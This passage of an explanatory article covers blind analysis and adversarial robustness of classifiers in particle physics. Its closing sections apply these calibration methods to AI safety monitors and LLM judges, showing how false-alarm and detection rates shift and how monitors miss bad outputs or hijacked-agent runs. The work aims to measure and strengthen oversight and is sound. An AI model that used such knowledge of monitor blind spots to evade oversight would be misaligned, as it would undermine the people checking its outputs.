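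### Simple cuts and physical quantities

Flek and colleagues conclude that simple cuts are much less sensitive to the altered events than networks are, but their evidence is clear only for the top-quark task. In the other two, the losses for cuts and networks are compatible within their uncertainties. More importantly, they designed the alterations to fool the networks and then applied the cuts to the same events. An attack aimed at the cuts would have moved events across the cut thresholds and might have done more harm.

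The networks also remained more efficient than the cuts. In the top-quark task, the cuts kept 39.4 percent of the signal at the same background rejection, while the network kept 58.0 percent even after the attack. The argument for cuts is that physicists can check a few limits on known quantities more thoroughly than they can check a network, so they are less likely to misjudge the efficiency.

Nachman and Shimmin made a fairer comparison by training a separate attacker against each of their networks. The network with four physical quantities lost 15 percent, compared with 25 percent for the other, but it had this advantage only when the attacker had to preserve the mass and transverse momentum. The network relied heavily on the mass, so this rule protected its best source of information. In the first attack, without this rule, both networks lost about 30 percent. Physical quantities therefore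 help mainly because physicists can check them in real data.

This may also explain why the smallest network in the study by Flek and colleagues lost the most. It had about 7,000 adjustable parameters and 12 physical inputs, and the attack could change its most important inputs directly. The larger networks combined many tracks, so they may have had other evidence available. But the networks also differed in their tasks and inputs, so the study cannot isolate the effect of size.

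Improving a classifier's performance can make it more vulnerable. Nachman and Shimmin stopped training their detailed network when it was only as good as the simpler one, and found it almost immune to the attack. Stein and colleagues found that their tagger became easier to fool as training progressed. Listed uncertainties can also grow as performance improves. *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2024) compares six top-quark taggers, one using 15 physical quantities and the others using individual particles. When ATLAS varied the inputs within known errors, the most accurate taggers had the largest uncertainties.

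### Training against the attack

Physicists can make a network more robust by including altered events in its training. Bechtle and colleagues repeatedly attacked a network on its training data and added the altered events to the sample. This reduced the fooling ratio on the Higgs task from about 0.70 to 0.20 on average, or 0.15 when they picked the best version for each network. Using a detector instead reduced it to 0.05–0.08. Flek and colleagues trained on a mixture of original and altered events. Afterwards, efficiency on the two kinds of event no longer differed clearly in any of the three tasks.

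Both groups tested the retrained networks on events altered to fool earlier networks. A retrained network may have new weak points that a fresh attack would find, and Bechtle and colleagues say it is very hard to build a network that withstands attacks based on its own settings. Stein and colleagues also made a fresh attack on each network. These attacks reduced the AUC for separating c-jets from light jets by 21 percent after ordinary training and by 8.2 percent after adversarial training. Adversarial training caused little loss of performance on unaltered jets.

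It matters more whether this training helps against errors that nobody designed. Stein's talk reports a test with real CMS data and DeepJet, a tagger with 613 inputs. CMS compared real and simulated distributions of three scores in each of three samples, which were rich in light jets, c-jets and b-jets respectively. Adversarial training improved the agreement in seven of the nine comparisons. In one of the other two, the retrained network identified c-jets better in real data than in simulation, so worse agreement did not mean worse performance. In *A modern framework for jet tagger development*, Stein (2023) also found better agreement for a transformer, but that comparison included only statistical uncertainties.

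These results weaken the objection that nature is not an adversary, at least as an argument against this kind of training. A network can benefit from being less sensitive to small changes even if real errors do not follow the worst direction. The amount of distortion still needs tuning, because the setting that worked almost perfectly for light jets was close to overcorrecting for c-jets.

CMS has since adopted the method for UParT, a transformer that identifies several kinds of jet. *Machine learning in online and offline reconstruction and identification with CMS* (2026) describes UParT as the experiment's best tagger for b-jets and c-jets. Even with robust training, CMS still needs measurements on real jets. *Run 3 performance and advances in heavy-flavor jet tagging in CMS* (Sarkar, 2024) describes scale factors as essential for correcting the differences between simulation and data.

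## Blind analysis

Nearly every method described so far requires physicists to make choices, such as where to put a threshold, which control region to trust or how large an uncertainty to assign. If they can see the result while choosing, they may unknowingly favor options that bring it closer to what they expect or hope for. Many experiments therefore use blind analysis, in which physicists settle the method before they see the result.

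### How honest work gives a biased result

Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, but everyone expects 8. An analysis contains two mistakes, one that raises the result by 2 and one that lowers it by 2, so it gives 10. The physicists are surprised and look for a mistake. They find the one that raised the result, correct it and get 8. This matches what they expected, so they stop looking and publish a value that is wrong by 2, even though their correction was justified.

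Klein and Roodman call this a stopping bias in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, and think it is probably the most common kind of bias in their field. Another kind comes from choosing thresholds. An analysis is often about equally sensitive over a wide range of thresholds, but the result fluctuates within that range because different thresholds select different events.

In Klein and Roodman's example, physicists apply ten thresholds in turn to 2,500 background events. Each should keep 90 percent of the events that reach it, leaving about 872 at the end. If the physicists watch the count and place each threshold so that it keeps 90.9 percent, the final count rises by 10.5 percent (1.01¹⁰ ≈ 1.105). The 91 extra events amount to a false signal of 3 sigma. Klein and Roodman concede that a bias this large requires either hard tuning or a lucky initial fluctuation.

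Searches for very rare processes are more vulnerable, because the result may depend on a handful of events. Nearly every event is unusual in some way, so physicists who examine events one by one can find a reason to keep or reject almost any event.

Nobody can estimate the size of such a bias, so physicists have to prevent it instead of giving it a nuisance parameter as they do for an uncertain jet energy.

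### Signs of bias in past measurements

Four measurements of the speed of light between 1930 and 1940 agreed with each other, but all were about 17 kilometers per second too low. A later review suggested that investigators had searched for errors until their results were close to the accepted value and then stopped.

Klein and Roodman looked for the same pattern in 83 measurements of four quantities, including the lifetime of the neutron. They divided each measurement's distance from a reference value by the measurement's stated error, squared the results, and added them. If the errors and reference values were correct, the sum should be about 83. It was 131 when they used the average published before each measurement, and 250 when they used the modern value. The measurements were thus closer to the earlier averages than to the modern values. However, Klein and Roodman had selected the four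 quantities, and experiments that share a technique may share an unnoticed error.

Measurements can also agree too well. Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* gives the example of measurements comparing the lifetimes of different B mesons, particles containing a bottom quark. The same kind of sum should have been about 13 but was only 4.5, and chance would produce a value that low 1.5 percent of the time. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* mentions similarly suspicious agreement among precise measurements at two electron colliders. Physicists who overstate their measurement uncertainties out of caution would produce the same pattern, so it does not prove that anyone steered a result.

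A group once claimed to have discovered free quarks. The physicist Luis Alvarez noticed that the claim depended on several corrections and on decisions about which data to accept, and he suggested a blind analysis. According to *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016), the group never published another result on free quarks.

### Choosing what to hide

If physicists know where a rare signal would appear in their data, they can hide that region. Physicists on the E791 experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory introduced this method around 1990 in a search for kaons decaying into a muon and an electron, a decay that established theory did not predict. The two particles would have a combined mass close to the kaon's and very little momentum at right angles to the beam. The physicists hid events with these properties while they used other events to choose their thresholds.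 When they then looked at the hidden region, they found no events.

Physicists usually make the box, the region whose events they keep hidden, somewhat larger than the signal region they expect to need. They can shrink the box later without having seen any of the events still in it, but they can't enlarge it without adding events they may have already seen. They also need to predict the background without using events in the box, for example from control regions.

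A precise measurement based on millions of events needs a different method, because physicists have to study those events closely. The KTeV experiment measured a tiny difference in kaon decays that reveals an asymmetry between matter and antimatter. Two earlier experiments had disagreed by about 2.5 sigma, so there were two published values that the new result might be expected to match. KTeV's fitting program therefore displayed

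x_hidden = s × x + C,

where x is the actual result, C is a secret random number and s is secretly either +1 or −1. Suppose x is 20, in units of one ten-thousandth, C is −35 and s is −1. The program shows −55. If an improved correction raises x to 22, it shows −57. The physicists learn that the correction changes the result by 2 units, but not in which direction. KTeV had to reveal s early to finish evaluating its systematic errors, but kept C secret until a week before it announced the result.

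A plot can sometimes reveal a result that the offset is meant to hide. In the BABAR experiment, physicists could have seen a similar asymmetry by comparing plots of the decay times of B mesons and their antiparticles. They mirrored one of the two distributions and shifted both by a secret amount, so that they could check the data for faults without seeing the asymmetry.

An offset is of little use if the result depends directly on a count that everyone can see. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada counted neutrons that neutrinos from the sun had knocked loose in heavy water. Physicists normally discarded data from the 20 seconds after a cosmic-ray particle passed through, because such particles also release neutrons. For the blind analysis, data from a short part of this period was secretly kept, which added an unknown number of real neutrons released by cosmic-ray particles to the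 count.

If the observatory had only added events, physicists would still have known that the true count was no higher than the one they saw. So it also removed a secret share of all events, between 20 and 40 percent. After restoring the data, it measured 4.90 million neutrinos per square centimeter per second. This agreed, well within the errors, with its earlier measurement of 5.09 million, and blinding had kept anyone from steering the analysis toward that value.

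### Planted signals

A hidden box can leave unexpected detector faults unnoticed. The LUX experiment looked for dark matter with 250 kilograms of liquid xenon in an underground laboratory in South Dakota. Its physicists wanted to examine every event to avoid this problem, as *Sub-GeV Dark Matter Searches and Electric Field Studies* (2019) explains, so they mixed fake signals into the data instead of hiding a box. This method is called salting.

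*Results from a search for dark matter in the complete LUX exposure* (Akerib, Alsum and colleagues, 2016) describes how the physicists made the fakes by combining pulses from real calibration events so that each pair resembled a dark matter particle striking a xenon nucleus. The number and energies of the fakes depended on four random settings that the analysts did not know. Someone outside the collaboration kept the list of when the fakes occurred and released it only after the physicists had fixed their selection and statistical model.

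Another dark matter experiment, CDMSlite, planned to replace some of its real data with 280 to 840 fake events. *Search for Low-Mass Dark Matter with CDMSlite Using a Profile Likelihood Fit* (2018) reports that 105 of the fake events remained in the signal region after selection, alongside 401 real ones. The analysts knew that an unknown number of real events would return after unblinding, so they had little to gain from adjusting thresholds to remove particular events.

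LIGO and Virgo, which search for gravitational waves with detectors in the United States and Italy, tested their whole discovery process by planting fake signals. A few members had permission to insert these secretly, and recorded any they inserted in a sealed envelope. On September 16, 2010, the detectors registered what looked like two very dense objects spiraling into each other. The signal seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so physicists called it the Big Dog.

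According to LIGO, the teams alerted telescopes, looked for instrumental causes and calculated that noise would produce such a signal about once in 7,000 years. They drafted a paper announcing evidence for gravitational waves, and an independent committee reviewed the work. The members then voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce. In March 2011, they opened the envelope and learned that the signal was fake.

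If the envelope had been empty, the teams would have submitted the paper as it was. According to a talk from LIGO (2017), the psychological benefit was that people eager for a discovery had a reason to doubt the signal, while people inclined to dismiss it had to consider that it might be real.

The exercise showed that the teams could find a signal and agree about it. It was a weaker test of whether they would reject a false one, because the fake was supposed to be indistinguishable from a real signal. The teams got the direction and the type of one object wrong because the software used to plant the signal was outdated. Once they allowed for the software's two bugs, their analysis gave the right values.

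Planting signals also means that an apparent discovery could be a planted signal. When LIGO detected its first gravitational wave in September 2015, physicists had to establish that nobody had inserted it. Evans (2015) reports that there had been no planned injection and that the team had not yet prepared the detectors for one. The physicists also had to consider unauthorized injections, including tampering with the control computers or the recorded data.

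### From a fixed method to the result

At CMS, at least two teams usually carry out the steps of an analysis independently. If they agree on the background, the wider collaboration reviews the method and only then permits unblinding, according to CMS. The result goes through further scrutiny before publication.

According to the experiment's description of its internal review, physicists make their work available to all members at least a week before presenting it to a specialist group at a pre-approval meeting. A committee, typically of three people, then questions them and may demand changes. The physicists freeze the documentation two weeks before a talk at which the collaboration decides whether to approve the analysis. For one measurement of Higgs bosons decaying into W bosons, five reviewers had 1,080 pages of internal documentation to read.

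Before physicists discovered the Higgs boson in 2012, the 2011 data had hinted at a particle with a mass near 125 GeV, so they might have been tempted to choose event selections that strengthened the hint. CERN Courier's *Inside story* (2012) describes how CMS hid the range where the particle was most likely to be, roughly 114 to 127 GeV, and used only the expected sensitivity of its analyses to improve them. All five main analyses used classifiers or similar methods.

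CMS had agreed on the unblinding procedure before it took the 2012 data. Reviewers had to declare the analyses ready before the unblinding. On June 15, the physicists showed the collaboration the hidden range for the first time, using the data they had checked so far. After that, they added new data without changing the method, and on July 4 they announced a 5-sigma excess. Roughly two fifths of the 2012 data had entered the analysis after the unblinding, so nobody could have adjusted the selection to suit that data.

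### Mistakes found after unblinding

Physicists disagree about what they may change once they have seen the result. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) sets a strict rule: an analysis is fully blind only if the collaboration agrees to accept the result without altering any step. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* describes a looser, unwritten rule that allows a change only if people would think you stupid for leaving something unchanged. Its example is a dark matter search in which every candidate appears at midnight on the first Saturday of the month.

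Klein and Roodman see no reason to publish a result that is known to be wrong. If events that are clearly background end up in the box because someone forgot a selection requirement, they would let physicists either keep the events and accept a weaker limit, or apply the missing requirement and work out how the late decision affects the statistics. Ideally, physicists choose between these options in advance. In either case, the paper should state what changed after unblinding, and nobody may move a threshold to include or exclude a particular event.

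LUX faced this situation when it removed its fake events. The remaining events included two kinds that could not have come from particles striking the liquid xenon. In one, about 80 percent of the first flash of light had reached a single sensor at the edge of the detector. Akerib and colleagues added two requirements to remove these events and reported this in the paper. Although they designed the requirements after seeing the remaining events, they set the limits using calibration data, and each requirement keeps more than 99 percent of genuine signal events. The requirements are therefore very unlikely to have hidden a real signal.

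### Keeping a classifier away from the result

Even if physicists agree not to look at the signal region, a network trained on events from that region may adapt to random fluctuations in them, and may then select an accidental excess when applied to the same events. Comparing many networks or thresholds on those events has a similar effect. Suppose 20 networks each select a different set of about 100 background events. If physicists keep the network with the highest count, they will on average find 19 events too many, almost a 2-sigma excess, even if each network was trained properly.

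In many analyses, physicists avoid this by training on simulated signal and on background from outside the signal region. LHCb did this in *Measurement of lepton universality parameters* (2022), a study of rare B meson decays, taking its background examples from real events with masses above the B meson's. It then chose thresholds that maximized the expected significance, estimating the signal size from theory rather than from the observed number of rare decays. LHCb also trained ten versions of each classifier, each leaving out a different tenth of the data, so that every event could be scored by a version that had not trained on it.

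This technique, called cross-training, is indispensable in searches for unspecified anomalies, where physicists train on the data they search. CMS describes its version in *Model-agnostic search for dijet resonances with anomalous jet substructure in proton-proton collisions* (2024). With 100,000 events, for example, it would work as follows:

1. Divide the events at random into five folds of 20,000.
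2. Train and validate a classifier on four of the folds.
3. Use it to select the most anomalous events in the fifth fold, for example the top 1 percent, or 200 events.
4. Repeat this until each fold has been the one left out.
5. Combine the five selections, here 1,000 events, and look for a bump in their mass distribution.

To make the scores more stable, CMS averaged four networks for each selection.

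If four of the folds happen to contain a cluster of similar background events, the network may learn to favor them. But the fifth fold is unlikely to contain the same cluster, so the excess will probably not appear there. A real particle would leave similar events in all five folds. In a simulated search that *Anomaly Detection for Physics Analysis and Less than Supervised Learning* (2020) reviews, this kind of training raised a signal's significance from 1.5 to 7 sigma. When there was no signal, the method produced no more small p-values than expected by chance.

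Choosing between networks requires separate data as well. In *Dijet resonance search with weak supervision* (2020), ATLAS trained several networks from different random starting points. With five folds, it would use three for training, a fourth to choose the best network and the fifth for the search. CMS also separated training data from search data in a method where another network helped select the anomalous events. It divided the data into 20 folds, trained one such network on each, and selected events in each fold using the average of the 19 networks trained on the other folds.

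Physicists still need blinding when they use cross-training, because they can tune the analysis to a fluctuation if they look at the combined result, change the network's inputs and start again. They also still need the tests for false alarms, because cross-training does not remove a dependence on mass that all the folds share.

ATLAS separated the choice of a signal region from its test more completely in *A strategy for a general search for new phenomena* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2019). It sorted the 2015 data into more than 700 classes, such as events with two muons and a jet, and a program searched more than 100,000 regions for differences from the simulation. With so many regions, large deviations are common by chance. In about 15 percent of artificial experiments without a signal, at least one class contained a deviation with a p-value below 1 in 10,000.

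ATLAS therefore treats a deviation only as a reason to look further, and only if fewer than 5 percent of such artificial experiments produce one as large. Physicists first re-examine it in the same data with a better background estimate. If the deviation survives, they fix that region as the signal region and test it in a new dataset of similar or larger size, keeping the new data in the region hidden until the end. Because they test only one or a few regions, they no longer have to allow for the thousands they searched. The 2015 data contained no deviation large enough to start this second stage. The disadvantage compared with cross-training is that the first dataset cannot count toward the final significance.

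### Costs and blind spots

Symmetry's *The facts and nothing but the facts* reports that blind analyses are harder to design and take longer, and that some physicists resent spending time on fake data. Klein and Roodman say, however, that in their examples the only delay came from people checking their work more carefully before unblinding.

Klein and Roodman take the danger of missing something obvious more seriously. The physicist Burt Richter told them about a search for a rare decay of the pion, in which the team concentrated on reducing background because an earlier experiment had ruled out all but a tiny signal. The team then heard that CERN had found a signal about a hundred times larger than that limit. Richter changed a setting and immediately saw the signal, which had been visible since the first day. Klein and Roodman recommend letting physicists fully explore a small part of the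 data, which would have revealed a signal that large.

Chekanov (2021), in *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics*, argues that blinding is unsuitable for many searches at the LHC. In a search for bumps in the mass of two jets, theory predicts the background to a few percent, but physicists look for deviations of less than a few parts in a thousand, so they cannot fix an accurate enough prediction in advance. If they find an excess, they will investigate it using the unblinded data anyway. Chekanov would rather look at the data directly, using standard selections that other groups have developed, and put the effort into checks afterwards.

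This proposal preserves part of the purpose of blinding, because the people who see the result do not choose the selections. Chekanov also points out that physicists discovered the W boson, the gluon and the top quark without blinding. That is weaker evidence, since a list of successes leaves out false discoveries, and Chekanov admits that it is hard to know how many false discoveries blinding has prevented. It is easier to accept the complaint that papers often omit how strictly physicists applied blinding. At the LHC, the same team often prepares and analyzes the data, so nothing may physically stop its members from looking at the blinded data.

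Blinding also cannot correct an error that affects both the simulation and the control data. LHCb had this problem when it compared how often B mesons decay into a kaon and two muons with how often they decay into a kaon and two electrons. The predicted ratio is within about 1 percent of 1. *Test of lepton universality in beauty-quark decays* (LHCb Collaboration, 2021) reported a ratio of 0.846, which was 3.1 sigma below the prediction, even though the physicists had fixed their procedure and completed their checks before they looked at the result.

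One of the checks used a much more common decay with the same final particles, for which the ratio is known to be 1. It gave 0.981, with an uncertainty of 0.020. But in some of the rare decays, the detector had misidentified other particles as electrons, which inflated the electron count and lowered the ratio. The common decay was probably a poor test for this error because it has so many more events. Adding 100 misidentified events to 1,000 rare decays would raise the count by 10 percent, but adding them to 100,000 common decays would raise it by only 0.1 percent.

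*b→sℓℓ and Lepton Universality at LHCb* (2023) explains how a new analysis changed the result. Stricter identification of electrons raised the ratio by 0.064, and accounting for the remaining misidentified particles raised it by another 0.038. Together they bring the ratio to about 0.95, close enough to 1 to remove the evidence for new physics. Random differences between the two selections would account for a shift of only about 0.033.

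More than half of the data in the 2021 result came from an earlier measurement that had used essentially the same method and found a low ratio. Because the physicists kept that method, they could not tune it to the new data, but they also repeated its treatment of the background.

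## Applying these measurements to AI systems under distribution shift

Developers of AI systems also depend on classifiers they cannot interpret. Monitors flag outputs that may be harmful, and LLM judges grade other language models' answers as right or wrong. Developers usually measure how often such a classifier errs on one collection of examples and then use it on another. Physicists do the same with a tagger calibrated on top-quark events, and some of their methods carry over directly. Whether a method works depends mainly on how the two collections differ.

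### Three kinds of shift

Let x stand for an AI system's output and its context, and y for the correct label, here "bad" or "harmless".

In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs p(x) changes, but p(y|x), the probability that a given output is bad, stays the same. For example, a chatbot may gain many users who write in Portuguese. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) defines a label shift as a change in p(y) that leaves p(x|y) the same. For example, bad outputs may become more common but still look like earlier bad outputs. In a concept shift, p(y|x) itself changes. For example, if a company forbids its AI agent to email customers, an email that used to be harmless now counts as a bad output.

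| Shift | What stays the same | What old error rates can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift | How bad outputs look, and how harmless ones look | Give the new share of bad outputs |
| Covariate shift | The correct label for each input | Give new average error rates, if known for every kind of input |
| Concept shift | Possibly nothing | Nothing reliable without new labels |

A monitor's detection rate corresponds to a tagger's efficiency, and its false-alarm rate corresponds to the tagger's mistag rate. Label shift changes neither rate, just as a tagger's efficiency stays the same when b-jets become rarer.

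Covariate shift can change both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, because each is an average over many kinds of input. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector, at a threshold meant to catch 80 percent of attacks, flagged 12 percent of ordinary harmless runs but 39 percent of harmless runs that were hard to tell from attacks. Its overall false-alarm rate is therefore about 15 percent if a tenth of harmless runs are hard, and about 20 percent if three tenths are. Evaluators who know the rate for each kind of run can calculate the average for a new mix, much as ATLAS uses separate scale factors for different ranges of jet momentum. They cannot do this for a kind of input that was missing from the test.

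A control region can help when the error rates have changed. For an AI system, the control region would be a part of its live traffic where people can establish the right label without the monitor, such as coding tasks with automatic tests. Suppose the monitor's false-alarm rate on these tasks rises from 1 to 1.8 percent. Evaluators could multiply the false-alarm rate for all other tasks by 1.8, but this is right only if the cause of the rise affects those tasks equally. A control region therefore corrects for a concept shift only if the same change happens there. For example, coding tasks would not show the effect of a ban on emailing customers.

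### A monitor whose false-alarm rate has changed

Suppose a monitor detects 90 percent of bad outputs and falsely flags 1 percent of harmless ones. In use, it flags 2 percent of all outputs. If θ is the share of outputs that are bad, r the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the flagged share is

p = rθ + f(1 − θ),

and therefore

θ = (p − f) / (r − f).

This gives 0.01/0.89, so 1.1 percent of outputs are bad. The formula is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for disease screening. It comes from the same equation that physicists solve for the b-jet efficiency, but here the efficiency is known and we solve for the share of bad outputs.

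If the false-alarm rate in deployment is actually 1.8 percent, the estimate falls to 0.002/0.882, or 0.23 percent. An error of less than one percentage point in the false-alarm rate would make the problem look five times as large as it is.

To measure the rate in use, people would have to label real outputs. A rate f measured on n harmless outputs has a random error (one standard deviation) of √[f(1 − f)/n], which is 0.2 percentage points for about 4,400 harmless outputs. A 95 percent interval with the same half-width would take about 17,000. Even with that precision, the estimate of bad outputs is 0.23 ± 0.23 percent, which is compatible with zero.

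The same labels are more useful for estimating the rate of bad outputs directly, without the monitor. To find 4,400 harmless outputs in a random sample, people have to read about 4,410, and around ten of those will be bad. Counting the bad ones gives a rate of 0.23 ± 0.07 percent.

Labeling outputs that the monitor has flagged takes even less work. About half of them are bad if the false-alarm rate is 1 percent, but only one in ten if it is 1.8 percent. Reading 200 flagged outputs would easily distinguish these cases and measure the false-alarm rate to about 0.04 percentage points. However, flagged outputs don't show what the monitor missed. If it now detects only 45 percent of bad outputs, the true share of bad outputs is twice what this calculation gives. A sound check therefore also needs a random sample of unflagged outputs. In a sample of 4,400, people would find about one bad output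 if the detection rate is still 90 percent and about 11 if it has fallen to 45 percent.

Pinterest runs a system of this kind every day to estimate the share of viewed content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. An existing safety model gives each item a risk score, and the system draws a random sample in which risky and widely seen items are more likely to be selected. A language model labels the sample. Each item then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so an item ten times as likely to be drawn counts a tenth as much. Even items with low scores have some chance of selection. As in a collider analysis, a poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

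The language model's labels can still be wrong. Dobi and colleagues note that when 0.1 percent of views involve a violation and the false-alarm rate is also 0.1 percent, about half of the violations the model reports are false. They measure the model's error rates against human labels on items drawn by the same sampling method, and recommend applying the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured violation rate. If the measured violation rate suddenly rises, they relabel the same items and send the most influential ones to experts before accepting the rise as real.

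The correction has limits that more data from the monitor cannot overcome. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an LLM judge that caught roughly 20 percent of the fault patterns in AI agents that handle transactions. On one set of conversations, the judge flagged nothing. No formula can recover the true fault rate from that result, because the flagged share would be zero whether the system had no faults or the judge failed to detect them. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a different failure on one dataset, where the judge's specificity (the share of negative cases it leaves unflagged) was estimated from only three labels and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

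### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

Human labels are accurate but expensive, while machine labels are cheap but biased. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a way to combine them. For a simple average, such as a model's accuracy, the estimate is

θ = (average machine label on N unlabeled cases) − (average of machine label minus human label on n labeled cases).

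The first average is precise because N is large, and the second measures and removes its bias.

Suppose an LLM judge marks 80 percent of 100,000 answers as correct. People grade 1,000 answers from the same source and find 76 percent correct, while the judge marks 81 percent of these as correct. The judge is 5 points too generous, so the estimate is 75 percent. Its standard error is

√(σ²_diff/n + σ²_machine/N),

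where σ²_diff is the variance of the difference between machine and human labels, and σ²_machine that of the machine labels. If the judge and the people disagree on 7 percent of the answers, the standard error is 0.8 points, compared with 1.35 for the human grades alone. People would have to grade about 2,600 answers to do as well without the judge.

The method makes no assumption about how the machine produces its labels, so it suits systems that nobody can interpret. It does assume that the labeled cases are a random sample of the population the result describes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications to AI evaluation also assume that earlier results do not influence which cases people label next, though newer versions relax this second assumption.

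With a poor judge, the basic formula can be worse than using human labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a refined version that multiplies every machine label by a number λ. Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the machine. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. When the unlabeled sample is very large, the best value is approximately

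λ = θ(1 − θ)J / [p(1 − p)],

according to Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Here p is the share of cases the machine labels positive, and J is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. J is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that guesses.

For the monitor with 1.8 percent false alarms, the best λ is about 0.1. With 4,400 human labels, this λ reduces the error only slightly, from 0.072 percentage points for a direct human count to 0.068. With λ = 1, the error would be 0.20 points. The monitor's flags add little to the human count because nine in ten of them are false.

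### Old labels and new populations

Human labels often come from an earlier test with a different proportion of bad outputs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains that in this case the Rogan–Gladen correction can be right where prediction-powered inference is wrong.

Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of incorrect ones. If 75 percent of the answers in the old test were correct, the judge also marked 75 percent as correct, because its errors canceled. If only half of the new answers are correct and the judge's acceptance rates stay the same, it marks 60 percent as correct. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the bias measured on the old test, which was zero, and gives 60 percent. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), which is the correct 50 percent.

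This advantage depends on the judge's error rates staying the same. If people can label a random sample of current outputs, prediction-powered inference is safer because it does not need that assumption.

Lee and colleagues also ask when a corrected judge gives a better estimate than using the same number of human labels directly. By their formula, a judge equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be at least 85 percent accurate to do better, even in the most favorable case, when half of the answers are correct. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers, but one was good enough on an easier benchmark.

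A judge's error rates may also depend on whose answers it grades. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw grades from one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95 percent interval from 19 to 49. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and because the correction divides by J, it magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. Prediction-powered inference, with separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, and the interval, from 6 to 24 points, did not include the true value.

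ATLAS has a similar problem when an analysis uses a different simulation program from the calibration, and solves it with additional factors of 1 to 3 percent. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and not sharing a correction if the values differ. A shared correction can still fail when this check finds no clear difference. This happened on mathematics questions, where the shared correction gave one of two practically equal models a confident lead of 9 points.

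Much smaller changes can matter when developers compare two versions of the same system. In an example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a new version answers 65 percent of tasks correctly, a real gain of 2 points. The judge makes some errors on both versions, so the measured gain would be only 1.7 points even if its error rates were the same for both. If the judge is also 3 points less likely to mark the new version's correct answers as correct, the score drops by another 0.65 × 3, or 1.95 points, and the measured change is −0.25 points.

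Replacing the judge also invalidates any correction made for the old one. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) compares judges for a system that turns questions into database queries. Among cases the production judge had flagged, one model mostly raised false alarms, while a newer model from the same company more often missed faults.

### Error bars that include prompts and graders

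The usual error bar on an AI benchmark covers only the random choice of questions. Evaluators also choose a grader, the wording of its instructions and various settings, and other reasonable choices could have produced a different score. Physicists would call the uncertainty from these choices systematic, because asking more questions does not reduce it.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimates these contributions by repeating an evaluation with different combinations of choices. Leaving out several terms for how the choices interact, the variance of the average score is

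σ²_questions/N + σ²_prompts/V + σ²_judges/M,

where N, V and M are the numbers of questions, prompt wordings and judges.

Suppose scores vary by 40 points from question to question and by 3 points from judge to judge, and prompts make no difference. With 1,000 questions and one judge, the usual error bar is 1.3 points, but the full error is 3.3. With 100,000 questions, the usual error bar shrinks to 0.13 points, but the full error only falls to 3.0. Using three judges on the original 1,000 questions would reduce the full error to 2.1 and require far less grading.

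Messing applied the method to 141 responses that four leading models gave to prompts from a safety benchmark. The choice among three judges accounted for 44 percent of the variance in the average score, and disagreements between judges about particular responses accounted for another 17 percent. Prompt wording by itself accounted for less than half a percent. In this study and one on political ideology, the usual error bars were 53 to 70 percent too small. Using three judges and three prompt wordings would halve the error but cost nine times as much as the simplest design.

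The largest source of error differs from one evaluation to another. Messing found that about 80 percent of the variance on a multiple-choice test, which needs no judge, came from the choice of questions. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) reports that for one pairing of judge and model, changing the format of the judge's instructions shifted its agreement with the correct labels by 5 to 6.5 points, while changing the randomness of its answers shifted agreement by at most 0.6 points. Messing therefore recommends a small pilot study to find out which choices matter.

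Disagreement among judges, like the difference between two simulation programs, is only a rough guide to error. Three judges trained on similar text may make the same mistake, producing a wrong score with a small error bar. Messing's method measures how reproducible a score is, but checking whether it is correct requires labels from outside the panel of judges.

A score's error bar depends on which population the score describes. *New Report*, published in 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has a larger uncertainty, so two models may differ clearly on the benchmark but not on the wider population. Neither error bar covers a deployment with different kinds of questions, because the wider population includes only questions like those in the benchmark.

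### Training for invariance

Physicists train some classifiers to ignore a particle's mass or the difference between simulation and data. Machine-learning researchers have tried something similar for AI systems that must work in unfamiliar settings. They collect training data from several environments and favor features that behave the same way in all of them, in the hope that these features will also work in a new one. In the best-known version, invariant risk minimization (IRM), they train the system to represent its inputs so that a single classifier is the best choice in every training environment.

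For example, suppose a monitor is trained on data from several companies. If the word "password" indicates a bad output at one company but is routine at another, the best way to use that word differs between them, so training with IRM should reduce the monitor's reliance on it.

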